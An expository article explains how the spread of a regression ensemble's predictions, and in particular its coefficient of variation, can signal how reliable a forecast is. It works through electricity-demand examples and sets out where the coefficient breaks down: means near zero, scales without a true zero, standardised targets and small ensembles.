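# Ensemble disagreement as a reliability signal for regression, and the coefficient of variation as its measure

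## Regression ensembles and the question of reliability

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the flow of a river, from known quantities. A regression ensemble is a set of models that all predict the same number. Their predictions rarely match exactly, and the spread among them can hint at how far a user should trust the ensemble's prediction. Users can compute this spread without knowing the true value. The usual measures are the standard deviation of the predictions and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean prediction.

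A regression model learns from examples, each of which pairs inputs with the value that actually occurred, the target. Forecasting electricity demand is a typical use. According to *Total load forecast*, a page by the Austrian grid operator APG, its day-ahead forecast uses past demand, the type of day (with a calendar of public holidays) and the temperature forecast for the following day. Training adjusts a model's parameters to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded targets. The most common measure of closeness is the squared error, (y − f(x))², where x is the inputs, f(x) the prediction and y the target.

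The error measure that a regression model is trained to minimize determines what its output means. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) show that the function with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation E[y | x], the average value of the target when the inputs are x. Suppose that demand averages 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on two kinds of day, but ranges from 99 to 101 on one and from 80 to 120 on the other. A perfectly trained model outputs 100 for both. As Duarte and colleagues note, such a function gives only a point estimate. Some regression methods model the whole distribution of y, but an ordinary model outputs the same number whether it is likely to be off by 1 GWh or by 20.

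### Why past accuracy is not enough

A model's track record fills part of the gap. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, reports its average forecast error every month. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put it at 1.60 per cent over all hours of July 2026 and 1.77 per cent at the daily peaks. For December 2022, Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gave 2.08 and 2.20 per cent, which is only slightly worse, although that month included Winter Storm Elliott. PJM forecast a load of about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December, but the actual load was about 136,000 according to the American Public Power Association, so the forecast was roughly 7 per cent too low. Chen lists load "much higher than forecast" among the causes of the shortages that PJM recorded on that day and the next.

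Forecasts can miss in either direction. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, reported an average hourly error of 1.73 per cent for January 2026, close to the July figure. Yet the trade publication RTO Insider reported in *PJM* (2026) that the operator overestimated demand during that month's winter storm and that its errors were relatively high. After the 2022 storm, S&P Global quoted the energy consultant Alison Silverstein, who called the usual average error "wholly inappropriate" as a yardstick because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". The average is defensible for comparing forecasting methods over a year, but it is of little use to someone who has to schedule power stations for tomorrow and wants to know whether tomorrow's forecast will have a large error.

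The true value would show whether a prediction was reliable, but it arrives too late. Article 6 of European Regulation 543/2013, *Information on total load*, requires publication of the day-ahead forecast at least two hours before the day-ahead market closes, but allows publication of the actual demand up to an hour after the operating period. APG publishes its forecast for the following day at 08:00, so the demand for the last hour of that day is not known until forty hours later, after the market has closed and the power stations have run.

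Electricity is a favourable case because the true values arrive on a fixed schedule. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) contrasts such constant delays with cases in which the model's decision determines whether the true value is ever observed. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to monitor a model without true values. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a method from the open-source project NannyML that estimates the accuracy of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, from the probabilities it attaches to its answers. The estimates typically become too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Ordinary regression lacks the probabilities this method needs, because it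 produces only point estimates.

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, hypothesise that good models behave alike only on data similar to their training data. If that is right, disagreement during use marks an untrustworthy prediction, and agreement gives some extra confidence. Their experiments concern yes-or-no predictions, where a vote near 50 per cent marks the greatest uncertainty. Numerical predictions have no votes to count, so disagreement between them needs a different measure.

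### Building an ensemble and measuring its spread

The models in an ensemble are called its members. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) describes a general method for building an ensemble, in which one fixes the number of members, chooses a model type and a way of drawing training data for each, trains them all, and combines their predictions into one. This method allows several ways of making the members differ.

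The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to change only the random seed. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study from NVIDIA, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained the same neural network five times, each time with different random starting values and a different random order of the training data. Another way is to train each member on a different random sample of the data, as a random forest does with its decision trees. Zuin and Veloso gave each member a random subset of the input features. The members can also use different algorithms, such as a neural network, a random forest and a linear model. The choice affects how much the members differ, and members that are too much alike can agree on a wrong answer. Whatever the method, an ensemble of five requires five training runs, and every prediction requires five model evaluations.

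Let M be the number of members and f₁(x), …, f_M(x) their predictions for one input x. The ensemble mean, which serves as the ensemble's answer, is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x),$$

and the spread is the standard deviation of the members' predictions around it:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

Neither formula uses the target y, so both can be computed at the time of use. The spread has the same units as the target, here gigawatt-hours. Some authors, including Dewolf, divide by M instead of M − 1. With five members, this makes the spread about 11 per cent smaller, so anyone comparing published figures should check which divisor was used.

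An example makes the two quantities concrete. Five models forecast the daily electricity demand of a region, in gigawatt-hours, on two different days:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Ensemble mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 98 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Day B | 80 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 120 | 100 | 14.6 |

On day A the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10, and dividing by four gives a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. On day B they add up to 850, which gives a standard deviation of 14.6. A spread estimated from so few members is imprecise. Tangsali and colleagues give its relative standard error as about 1/√(2(M − 1)) if the members behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, which comes to 35 per cent for five members and would still be 16 per cent for twenty. The ninefold difference between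 the two days is far too large to be explained by this error, but a difference between 1.6 and 2.0 could easily be.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction can miss because the model is poor or because the quantity itself varies unpredictably. The uncertainty is called epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the second. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, define epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the domain in which it is valid. More data, better modelling or better theory can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that generates the data, and more data won't remove it as long as the kind of model stays the same. In the demand example, having few past heatwaves to learn from would be a source of epistemic uncertainty, and the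 unpredictable habits of a million households would be a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The two parts add up in a simple way. If θ stands for the parameters of the model, about which the training data D leave some doubt, then the variance of the outcome is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\bigr).$$

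The first term is the aleatoric part, the noise that remains when the parameters are known. The second is the epistemic part, which is how much the predicted average varies across plausible sets of parameters. An ensemble imitates the second term, with its members standing in for those sets. Members that each output a single number provide no estimate of the first term. Suppose that demand in the region fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5 GWh for reasons the inputs don't capture. Even if the spread measured the epistemic part perfectly, the standard deviation of the outcome around the forecast on day A would be √(1.6² + 5²), or about 5.2 GWh, more than three times the spread. On day B it would be about 15.4 GWh, and the noise would add little to the spread.

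The spread also does not capture all of the epistemic uncertainty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, split the expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions change with the training data. The survey counts both as epistemic, but ensemble methods mainly measure the variance of the members' outputs, which does not reflect a bias common to all members.

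The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. A die roll is random for a model given only the fact that someone threw a die, but predictable for one that tracks the die's motion in enough detail. Haußmann and colleagues therefore treat the split as dependent on the model in most practical cases, with an exception for quantum randomness. Similarly, a factory's shutdown days are noise for a model that uses only the weather and the calendar, but stop being noise once the factory's schedule becomes an input.

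*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have become overloaded and should be replaced by measures derived from the decision at hand and its loss function. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty, and includes a theorem that even correct training of an ensemble's members can destroy its epistemic signal. These objections matter little for interpreting an ensemble's spread, as long as "epistemic" is understood as relative to a set of inputs and a class of models.

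### Two meanings of "reliable"

The claim that a spread is a reliable guide to error can mean that inputs with a larger spread also have larger errors (ranking), or that the spread is as large as the errors (calibration). Testing either requires past predictions whose true values are now known.

Spreads can have either property without the other. Multiplying every spread by ten keeps the order of the days but destroys any calibration. Replacing every spread with one constant, the typical error over the whole year, makes the sizes right on average but leaves no information in the order. Haußmann and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a stated interval. Intervals can contain 95 per cent of outcomes overall without doing so for any particular kind of input. A grid operator's intervals could have excellent coverage over a year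 and still miss the true value in every winter storm.

The ensemble in the NVIDIA study ranked its errors moderately well but was poorly calibrated. Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction at each point of a car's surface from the car's shape, which otherwise requires a computationally intensive simulation. On 100 test cars of the body style used in training, they compared the spread at each point with the error there. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55. However, intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of the true values contained 68 per cent, and the errors were typically about three times as large as the spread. The researchers then multiplied the spreads for each predicted quantity by a constant between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on 100 other cars. Coverage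 rose to 95 per cent, and the ranking for each quantity stayed the same because multiplying by a positive constant does not change the order.

The property a user needs depends on the decision. An engineer who can rerun ten out of a hundred simulations needs only a good ranking to choose them. A grid operator deciding how many megawatts to hold in reserve needs to know the size of the likely error, which requires calibration. A common shortcut is to treat the members' predictions as draws from a normal distribution and take the ensemble mean plus or minus 1.65 spreads as a 90 per cent interval. For the demand example this gives 97.4 to 102.6 GWh on day A and about 76 to 124 GWh on day B. Dewolf, who sets out this construction, warns that an ensemble's uncertainty estimate does not always have a straightforward probabilistic interpretation, because practical ensembles are often ad hoc.

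The ensemble mean is 100 on both days, so a user who saw only the mean would buy the same amount of power for each. A user who also saw the spreads might treat day A's forecast as safe and day B's as doubtful. This assumes that day B's error will probably be larger, which is a matter of ranking, and that day A's error will be no more than a few gigawatt-hours, which is a matter of calibration. How much of this can the user conclude from ten forecasts and no true value?

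## What agreement means when predictions are numbers

Agreement is easy to define when the members of an ensemble predict categories: two models agree on an input if they name the same category. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) counts a conflict whenever a model and a baseline give an example different labels. It measures the severity of predictive multiplicity as the largest share of examples on which a model of similar accuracy conflicts with the baseline. The usual measure for a whole ensemble is the share of members that vote for the winning category, so if eight of ten yes-or-no models give the same answer, agreement is 80 per cent. Zuin and Veloso grouped hospital test cases by this share and found that their ensemble was almost always right where its members agreed, and no better than guessing where the vote approached 50 per cent.

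The vote share also has a fixed maximum and minimum. Harispe, Gerard and Kler (2026), in *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework*, trained twenty neural networks to predict which of three flow regimes a device for making tiny droplets will run in. A unanimous vote gives 100 per cent agreement, and the most even split gives the winning regime 7 votes, or 35 per cent. The networks were unanimous on 14,361 of 15,000 artificial inputs. Counting their votes required no threshold for how far apart two predictions must be before they disagree.

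This does not carry over to numbers, because two networks with different random starting values will almost never output exactly the same value. On day A of the demand example, the five forecasts run from 98 to 102 GWh. Counted as votes, they are five different answers with one vote each, which gives 20 per cent agreement, the lowest possible score. Day B, with forecasts from 80 to 120 GWh, also scores 20 per cent. Sorting the forecasts into ranges first does not help much, because the result depends on where the boundaries fall. Day A's forecasts split two to three if the ranges are 90 to 100 and 100 to 110, but they all fall in the same range if it runs from 95 to 105.

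### Agreement within a tolerance

A better repair is to say that models f₁ and f₂ agree on an input x if their predictions differ by at most a tolerance ε, so that |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ ε. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein use this rule in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), which gives a procedure for correcting two models until they nearly agree. Five members form ten pairs. With a tolerance of 5 GWh, all ten pairs agree on day A and two agree on day B. With 0.5 GWh, no pair agrees on either day, and with 40 GWh, every pair agrees on both.

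The tolerance can also be a percentage of the ensemble mean. Five per cent is 5 GWh on both days, but it would be 3 GWh on a day with a mean of 60. Either way, two members that both agree with a third may not agree with each other, as they would if the predictions were categories. On day B the forecast of 95 agrees with 100, and 100 agrees with 105, but 95 and 105 do not agree. In a larger group, each forecast can therefore agree with the next highest while the lowest and highest are far apart.

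Someone has to choose the tolerance, and often also how many disagreements to accept. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, called the disagreement between two models significant if they differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5 per cent of cases. The models' predictions lay between 0 and 1, so two predictions could differ by a fifth of the range and still count as agreeing. These thresholds are conventions for an experiment, whereas a power buyer who pays penalties for any shortfall above 5 GWh has a practical reason to set the tolerance at 5. The model's developer cannot find that reason in the training data.

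### Distances between predictions

A tolerance test shows whether two forecasts disagree but not by how much. With a 5 GWh tolerance, forecasts 6 GWh apart and forecasts 40 GWh apart both count as disagreeing. The average distance between all pairs of forecasts reflects the size of the disagreement, and is 2 GWh on day A and 18 GWh on day B.

Theoretical work usually squares the differences between predictions. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) uses the mean squared difference in place of the count of differing labels, which was the norm in earlier studies of classifiers. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, call it "simple and standard", and count two models as approximately agreeing if it stays below some ε. Their average runs over all inputs, so it describes how similar two models are in general but can't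 flag a particular day. Flagging a day requires averaging over the pairs of ensemble members for that day's input, which gives 5 on day A and 425 on day B, in squared gigawatt-hours.

These figures are twice the variances of 2.5 and 212.5 behind the spreads of 1.6 and 14.6 GWh. This relation holds for any set of numbers if the variance is computed with the divisor M − 1, so squared pairwise distance and spread are the same measure in different units. The developer has to choose between squared and absolute differences, and squaring gives more weight to a member that is far from the rest. It is harder to decide how much spread is too much, because 1.6 GWh is little for a region that uses 100 GWh a day but a lot for a town that uses 3.

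If the members output whole probability distributions, these can overlap to a greater or lesser extent. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, turn this into a single number. For M equally weighted members with distributions p₁, …, p_M, it is

$$\hat I=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)}\Bigr),$$

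where D is a distance between two distributions. The result is 0 if all members output the same distribution, and approaches ln M, or 1.61 for five members, as the distributions move apart. The modeller must choose D from a list that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance. Berry and Meger show that the Kullback–Leibler version gives an upper bound on the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty and the Bhattacharyya version a lower bound.

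If each member's output is a normal distribution around its forecast with a standard deviation of 5 GWh, the noise assumed earlier, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.08 on day A, and 0.80 and 1.22 on day B. With the same five forecasts but a standard deviation of 20 GWh, the upper bound for day B would drop to 0.33. Here the scale is the noise that the members predict, so a gap of 20 GWh between two forecasts counts for much less when their distributions are wide than when they are narrow.

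### Agreement beyond chance

Statisticians who study human raters have long had to ask how much agreement would occur by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, describes one answer, Krippendorff's alpha, as a chance-corrected coefficient that works for any number of raters and any kind of scale. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numbers, D_o is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole data set. Alpha is 1 if the raters always match, and about 0 if two ratings of one item differ as much as two ratings picked at random.

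Anyone who applies alpha must choose a distance. In *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to his software package, Hughes (2021) lists (x − y)² for interval scales, on which only differences matter, and ((x − y)/(x + y))² for ratio scales, which have a true zero. With the ratio distance, a gap of 4 GWh counts a hundred times as much between 8 and 12 as between 98 and 102. Hughes warns against replacing the squares with absolute values, because that makes the estimate much too low.

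Alpha describes a set of inputs, and the choice of set matters as much as the choice of distance. With squared differences, days A and B together give an alpha of about −0.12. It is negative because both days have the same mean, so the forecasts vary slightly more within each day than across both days. A single unusual item can also lower alpha. In one of Hughes's examples, four raters gave the same item the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and leaving that item out raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

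### Where the definitions part ways

If a steady factory uses most of a region's electricity, daily demand might always lie between 98 and 102 GWh. Five models that have learned nothing and output random values from that range will then always agree within 5 per cent. Alpha can show that this agreement is uninformative. For example, if five models forecast 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 GWh for one day and 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 for the next, they never differ by more than 4 GWh on either day, but alpha is 0. If the second day's forecasts ran from 58 to 62 instead, alpha would be 0.99. Hughes explains this using a simple model with normally distributed ratings, in which alpha is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items. Alpha therefore falls when the items hardly differ.

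Alpha is the right measure for a researcher who wants to know whether the members have learned anything, but a power buyer who needs the forecast to be within 5 GWh doesn't need it here, because even a random value from the range in this region is close enough. Agreement among models that have learned nothing is more dangerous where the target does vary. Eaton and colleagues describe ensembles that combine a few models drawn from a pool in which almost every model is useless. Two such ensembles will agree closely, and both will have large errors.

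Large differences can also be harmless. Black-box optimisation is the search for the best input to a slow simulation when only its outputs are available, and engineers often search faster models of it first. Audet, Le Digabel and Saltet (2021), in *Quantifying uncertainty with ensembles of surrogates for blackbox optimization*, compare a model f₁ with f₂ = f₁/10 + 20 and f₃ = −f₁. Where f₁ is 1, f₂ is much further from it, at 20.1, than f₃ is, at −1. But f₂ rises and falls with f₁ and has its minimum at the same input, while f₃ has its minimum where f₁ is largest. Two models that differ by a constant also have their minimum at the same input. If one predicts costs of 10, 12 and 15 for three designs and the other predicts 30, 32 and 35, the first design has the lowest predicted cost in both.

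Audet and colleagues therefore measure disagreement by direction. One of their formulas takes a set of small steps away from an input and calculates the share for which one model predicts a decrease and the other does not. A solution meets a constraint if some quantity is zero or less, so for constraints they check whether the two models' predictions of that quantity fall on the same side of zero.

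Models with nearly equal predictions can also lead to different decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, imagine a hospital that treats a patient if the predicted probability of illness is above one half. They apply Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's procedure to two models of eight patients. The models then agree on every probability, but one patient's recommendation has changed from correct to wrong.

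The same happens in the demand example. If a grid operator starts a reserve plant whenever the forecast exceeds 100 GWh, day A's members split three to two despite their tiny spread. If the limit is 130 GWh, day B's members are unanimous. Once a decision has a fixed cut-off, the vote share can measure agreement again, and it can rank the two days in the opposite order from the spread.

One number also cannot show how the members are arranged. The following three days have the same ensemble mean and, to one decimal, the same spread:

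| | Forecasts (GWh) | Ensemble mean | Spread | Average distance between pairs | Pairs within 5 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day B | 80, 95, 100, 105, 120 | 100 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 2 of 10 |
| Day C | 92, 93, 94, 95, 126 | 100 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Day D | 89, 89, 90, 116, 116 | 100 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 4 of 10 |

On day C four members agree and one is far off. Without that member, the mean would be 93.5 and the spread 1.3. It may be a failed training run, or it may be the only member that has picked up the effect of a rare cold spell, and the five predictions alone don't show which. When Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a set with random predictors one at a time, two or three replacements made a majority vote much worse. Harispe and colleagues screened their members beforehand and kept only droplet-size networks with an average error of at most 7 per cent. Such screening doesn't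 remove a generally good member that is wrong on a single day.

On day D the members form two tight groups. Perhaps three of them have learned that demand falls on a local holiday and two have not. Demand is then likely to be near 90 or near 116, and no member predicts the ensemble mean of 100. A plot would show this, but nobody can inspect thousands of plots. Checking for agreement on the category first sometimes helps. Droplet size is meaningful only in dripping, one of the device's three regimes, so Harispe and colleagues compared size predictions only for inputs that at least 18 of the 20 regime networks classed as dripping.

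### Vectors and trajectories

Many models output several numbers, so researchers must also decide how to combine the disagreements about each one. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, trained five networks to predict the path of a car over the next 30 time steps. They took each network's most probable path, computed the variance of the final x-coordinates and of the final y-coordinates across the five networks, and used the larger variance. If it reached a threshold tuned on the training data, the system switched to a second predictor, which assumes that drivers plan their routes.

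This rule ignores everything before the end of the path, so two networks that send the car around opposite sides of an obstacle to the same place count as agreeing perfectly. The score also depends on the direction of the axes. If the five end points lie along a diagonal, each coordinate has only half of the variance along that line, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would double the score. Adding the two variances would avoid this. Sun and colleagues tried several measures and found that their rule performed best, but cautioned that the results were "very sensitive to the choice of a metric".

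Adding variances only makes sense if the outputs share a unit. The networks in the NVIDIA car study predict both pressure and friction, so each quantity would need its own scale first. Distances between distributions make this easier because they use each output's predicted noise as its scale. Berry and Meger used such distances to choose new training data for models of simulated robots. For a robot with 257 outputs, the final test error was 3.4 with the Kullback–Leibler version, 6.6 with randomly chosen data, and 10.7 with an older method that estimates the same uncertainty by sampling.

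Agreement between numbers is a matter of degree, and that degree is meaningful only relative to a scale that someone chooses. When Zuin and Veloso moved from yes-or-no predictions to electricity demand, they called two predictions similar if they lie within a "context-dependent range". They chose the coefficient of variation, which scales the spread of the predictions by the ensemble mean. Harispe and colleagues used the same measure for droplet sizes, but still had to decide how much disagreement was unacceptable. They set the limit at 20 per cent, reasoning that a less certain prediction would be useless to anyone who must keep droplet size within a narrow tolerance.

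## The coefficient of variation and where it breaks down

The coefficient of variation of an ensemble's predictions for one input is the spread divided by the absolute value of the ensemble mean:

$$c(x)=\frac{s(x)}{|\bar f(x)|}.$$

On day A of the demand example, the spread is 1.6 GWh and the mean is 100 GWh, so the coefficient of variation is 1.6 per cent. On day B, the spread is 14.6 GWh and the coefficient is 14.6 per cent. The spreads and percentages have the same digits only because the mean is 100 GWh on both days.

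According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Coefficient of variation*, Karl Pearson proposed the ratio in 1895, and the mean must be positive. Arachchige, Prendergast and Staudte (2019), in *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation*, mention its wide use in analytical chemistry, where it expresses how closely repeated measurements agree. In an ensemble, the members' predictions take the place of the repeated measurements. The absolute value in the denominator extends the measure to quantities that are always negative, such as exports that an operator records as negative demand, but it does not help when the predictions for one input have different signs.

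### What division by the mean changes

Dividing the spread by the mean cancels the units, which is why the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls the coefficient "dimensionless". Converting the five forecasts for day A from gigawatt-hours to megawatt-hours makes the spread and the mean a thousand times larger, but the coefficient is still 1.6 per cent. A user can therefore apply one limit, such as 20 per cent, to both a river's flow in cubic metres per second and a town's demand in gigawatt-hours.

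Division also adjusts for size. Suppose that three models forecast 8, 10 and 12 GWh for a village and 980, 1,000 and 1,020 GWh for a city:

| | Ensemble mean (GWh) | Spread (GWh) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| City | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The city has ten times the village's spread but a tenth of its coefficient, so the two measures rank the forecasts in opposite orders. Which order is right depends on whether absolute or relative errors matter. A supplier who pays a fixed penalty for every missing gigawatt-hour should use the spread, because an error of 20 GWh in the city costs ten times as much as an error of 2 GWh in the village. An engineer who gives each network 10 per cent more capacity than its forecast should use the coefficient, because an error of one spread in the village would be twice the margin.

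The coefficient of variation works best when errors grow roughly in proportion to the quantity being predicted. If the standard deviation of the members' predictions is always about 0.5 GWh, the coefficient is about 50 per cent for a demand of 1 GWh and 0.05 per cent for a demand of 1,000 GWh. Ranking predictions by the coefficient would then do little more than rank them by size. *Note on the coefficient of variation properties* (Santos and Dias, 2021) repeats a warning against using the measure to compare extremely different magnitudes.

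The denominator is the ensemble's mean prediction, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the true demand is 100 GWh, and one ensemble predicts 50 and another 200, each with a spread of 5. Their coefficients are 10 per cent and 2.5 per cent, although the second ensemble's error is twice as large. For the same spread, an ensemble that predicts too much gets a lower coefficient than one that predicts too little. *Coefficient of variation* (Kvålseth, 2017) lists this sensitivity to errors in the mean among five limitations of Pearson's measure.

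With only two members the coefficient has a simple form. If the predictions a and b are both positive, the mean is (a + b)/2 and each prediction lies |a − b|/2 away from it. With the number of members as the divisor in the variance, the standard deviation is also |a − b|/2, so

$$c=\frac{|a-b|/2}{(a+b)/2}=\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}.$$

For predictions of 90 and 110, |a − b|/(a + b) is 20/200, or 10 per cent. With the divisor M − 1, which is 1 here, the result is larger by a factor of √2, or 14.1 per cent. Hughes recommends the square of |a − b|/(a + b) as the distance for ratio scales in Krippendorff's alpha.

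### Means near zero

If the village has many solar panels, its supplier might forecast net demand, which is demand minus solar output and can be negative. Suppose the three models predict −1, 0 and 2 GWh. The mean is 0.33 and the spread is 1.53, so the coefficient is about 460 per cent. If the third model had predicted 1.1 instead, the predictions would be closer together, with a spread of 1.05, but the mean would fall to 0.033 and the coefficient would rise to about 3,150 per cent. With predictions of −1, 0 and 1, the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

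This problem can also occur when every prediction is positive. Suppose that solar panels reliably supply 97 GWh on day A. The five forecasts of net demand are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 GWh. The members disagree as much as before, and the supplier faces the same errors, but the coefficient has risen from 1.6 to 53 per cent. Santos and Dias prove in general that adding a constant to every value changes the coefficient, because it changes the mean but not the standard deviation.

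*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of 40 small networks trained to reproduce three coefficients of a turbulence model, all of which lie between −1 and 1. In the outer parts of the input range, the true outputs are essentially zero and the ensemble's standard deviation was low. The coefficient of variation there could have taken almost any value, because it divides that small spread by a mean close to zero. The paper maps the standard deviation itself, which avoids the problem.

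Some programmers add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but the result then depends on the constant they choose. For predictions of −1, 0 and 1, the coefficient is 10,000 per cent with a constant of 0.01 and 100 per cent with a constant of 1.

Quantities that cannot be negative, such as river flow, have a milder version of the problem, because their coefficient has a maximum. For n non-negative predictions, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, since squaring the sum only adds products that are zero or positive. With n as the divisor, the variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean, and therefore

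$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} f_m^2-\bar f^{\,2}\;\le\; n\bar f^{\,2}-\bar f^{\,2}=(n-1)\bar f^{\,2}.$$

For non-negative predictions, the coefficient is at most √(n − 1), or 200 per cent for five members, if the standard deviation is calculated with the divisor n. With the divisor n − 1, the maximum is √n, or 224 per cent. Santos and Dias show that the coefficient reaches this maximum when all values but one are zero. If four models predict that a stream will be dry and the fifth predicts a flow of 10 cubic metres per second, the coefficient is 224 per cent. It is also 224 per cent if the fifth model predicts a negligible flow of 0.01. The forecasts rated least reliable by this measure could therefore be mostly for dry days.

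The maximum also depends on the size of the ensemble, so in 1952 Stuart Dodd proposed dividing the coefficient by √(n − 1), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Santos and Dias point out that this distorts comparisons between samples of different sizes. For day B, Dodd's version is 6.5 per cent. If each of the five forecasts appeared twice, the mean and standard deviation (with n as the divisor) would stay the same, but Dodd's version would fall to 4.3 per cent.

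### Scales without a true zero and standardised targets

The Celsius scale has its zero at the freezing point of water rather than at absolute zero, so ratios of Celsius temperatures have no physical meaning, and neither does a coefficient of variation computed from them. Three forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 °C have a mean of 2 and a sample standard deviation of 1, so their coefficient of variation is 50 per cent. The same forecasts give 5 per cent in Fahrenheit (33.8, 35.6 and 37.4 °F) and about 0.4 per cent in kelvin (274.15, 275.15 and 276.15 K). Forecasts of 21, 22 and 23 °C disagree by just as many degrees, but their coefficient is 4.5 per cent. Anyone who judged weather forecasts by the Celsius coefficient would conclude that they become unreliable near freezing.

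Kelvin has a true zero, so the coefficient is valid there, but it is not very useful. Outdoor temperatures lie roughly between 250 and 310 kelvin, so dividing the spread by the mean hardly changes how the forecasts rank. The spread alone is easier to understand because it is in degrees.

Machine learning often creates the same problem with targets that do have a true zero, because many developers standardise the targets before training by subtracting the training targets' mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how fast the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, moves up or down out of control. They standardised the growth rates because these covered a very wide range, from 5 to 1,200 per second.

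If a program computes the coefficient from the standardised outputs, σ cancels but μ does not:

$$\frac{s/\sigma}{\left|(\bar f-\mu)/\sigma\right|}=\frac{s}{|\bar f-\mu|}.$$

When the outputs are standardised, the denominator becomes the distance of the prediction from the training average. Suppose this average is 100 GWh and the members' spread is 1.6 GWh on each of three days, with mean predictions of 101, 110 and 140 GWh. The coefficients are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.1 per cent in the original units, but about 160, 16 and 4 per cent after standardisation. The most ordinary day, for which the models probably had the most training data, then appears to be the least reliable by a wide margin.

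A developer can fix this by converting the predictions back to the original units before dividing by the mean. Kumar and colleagues made the same conversion before they reported their errors. Alternatively, a developer can skip the division and use the spread of the standardised outputs, s/σ, which already has no units and does not depend on where zero lies.

### Few members and outlying members

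A coefficient from a small ensemble is a rough estimate of the value that a very large ensemble of the same kind would give. Arachchige and colleagues quote a formula, published by Miller in 1991, for the variance of such an estimate when the sample is large. Dividing its square root by the coefficient gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5+c^2}{n-1}}.$$

The 0.5 comes from the uncertainty of the standard deviation and the c² from the uncertainty of the mean. For five members and a small coefficient, the relative error is about 35 per cent, the same as for the standard deviation alone. For a coefficient of 100 per cent it is 61 per cent, because the mean is then uncertain too. The formula assumes normally distributed values and is only approximate for so few of them.

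Arachchige and colleagues also list a chi-square confidence interval by Gulhar and colleagues. With five members, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the computed coefficient, which is 0.9 to 4.5 per cent for day A and 8.7 to 42 per cent for day B. The intervals do not overlap, so five members are enough to tell these two days apart.

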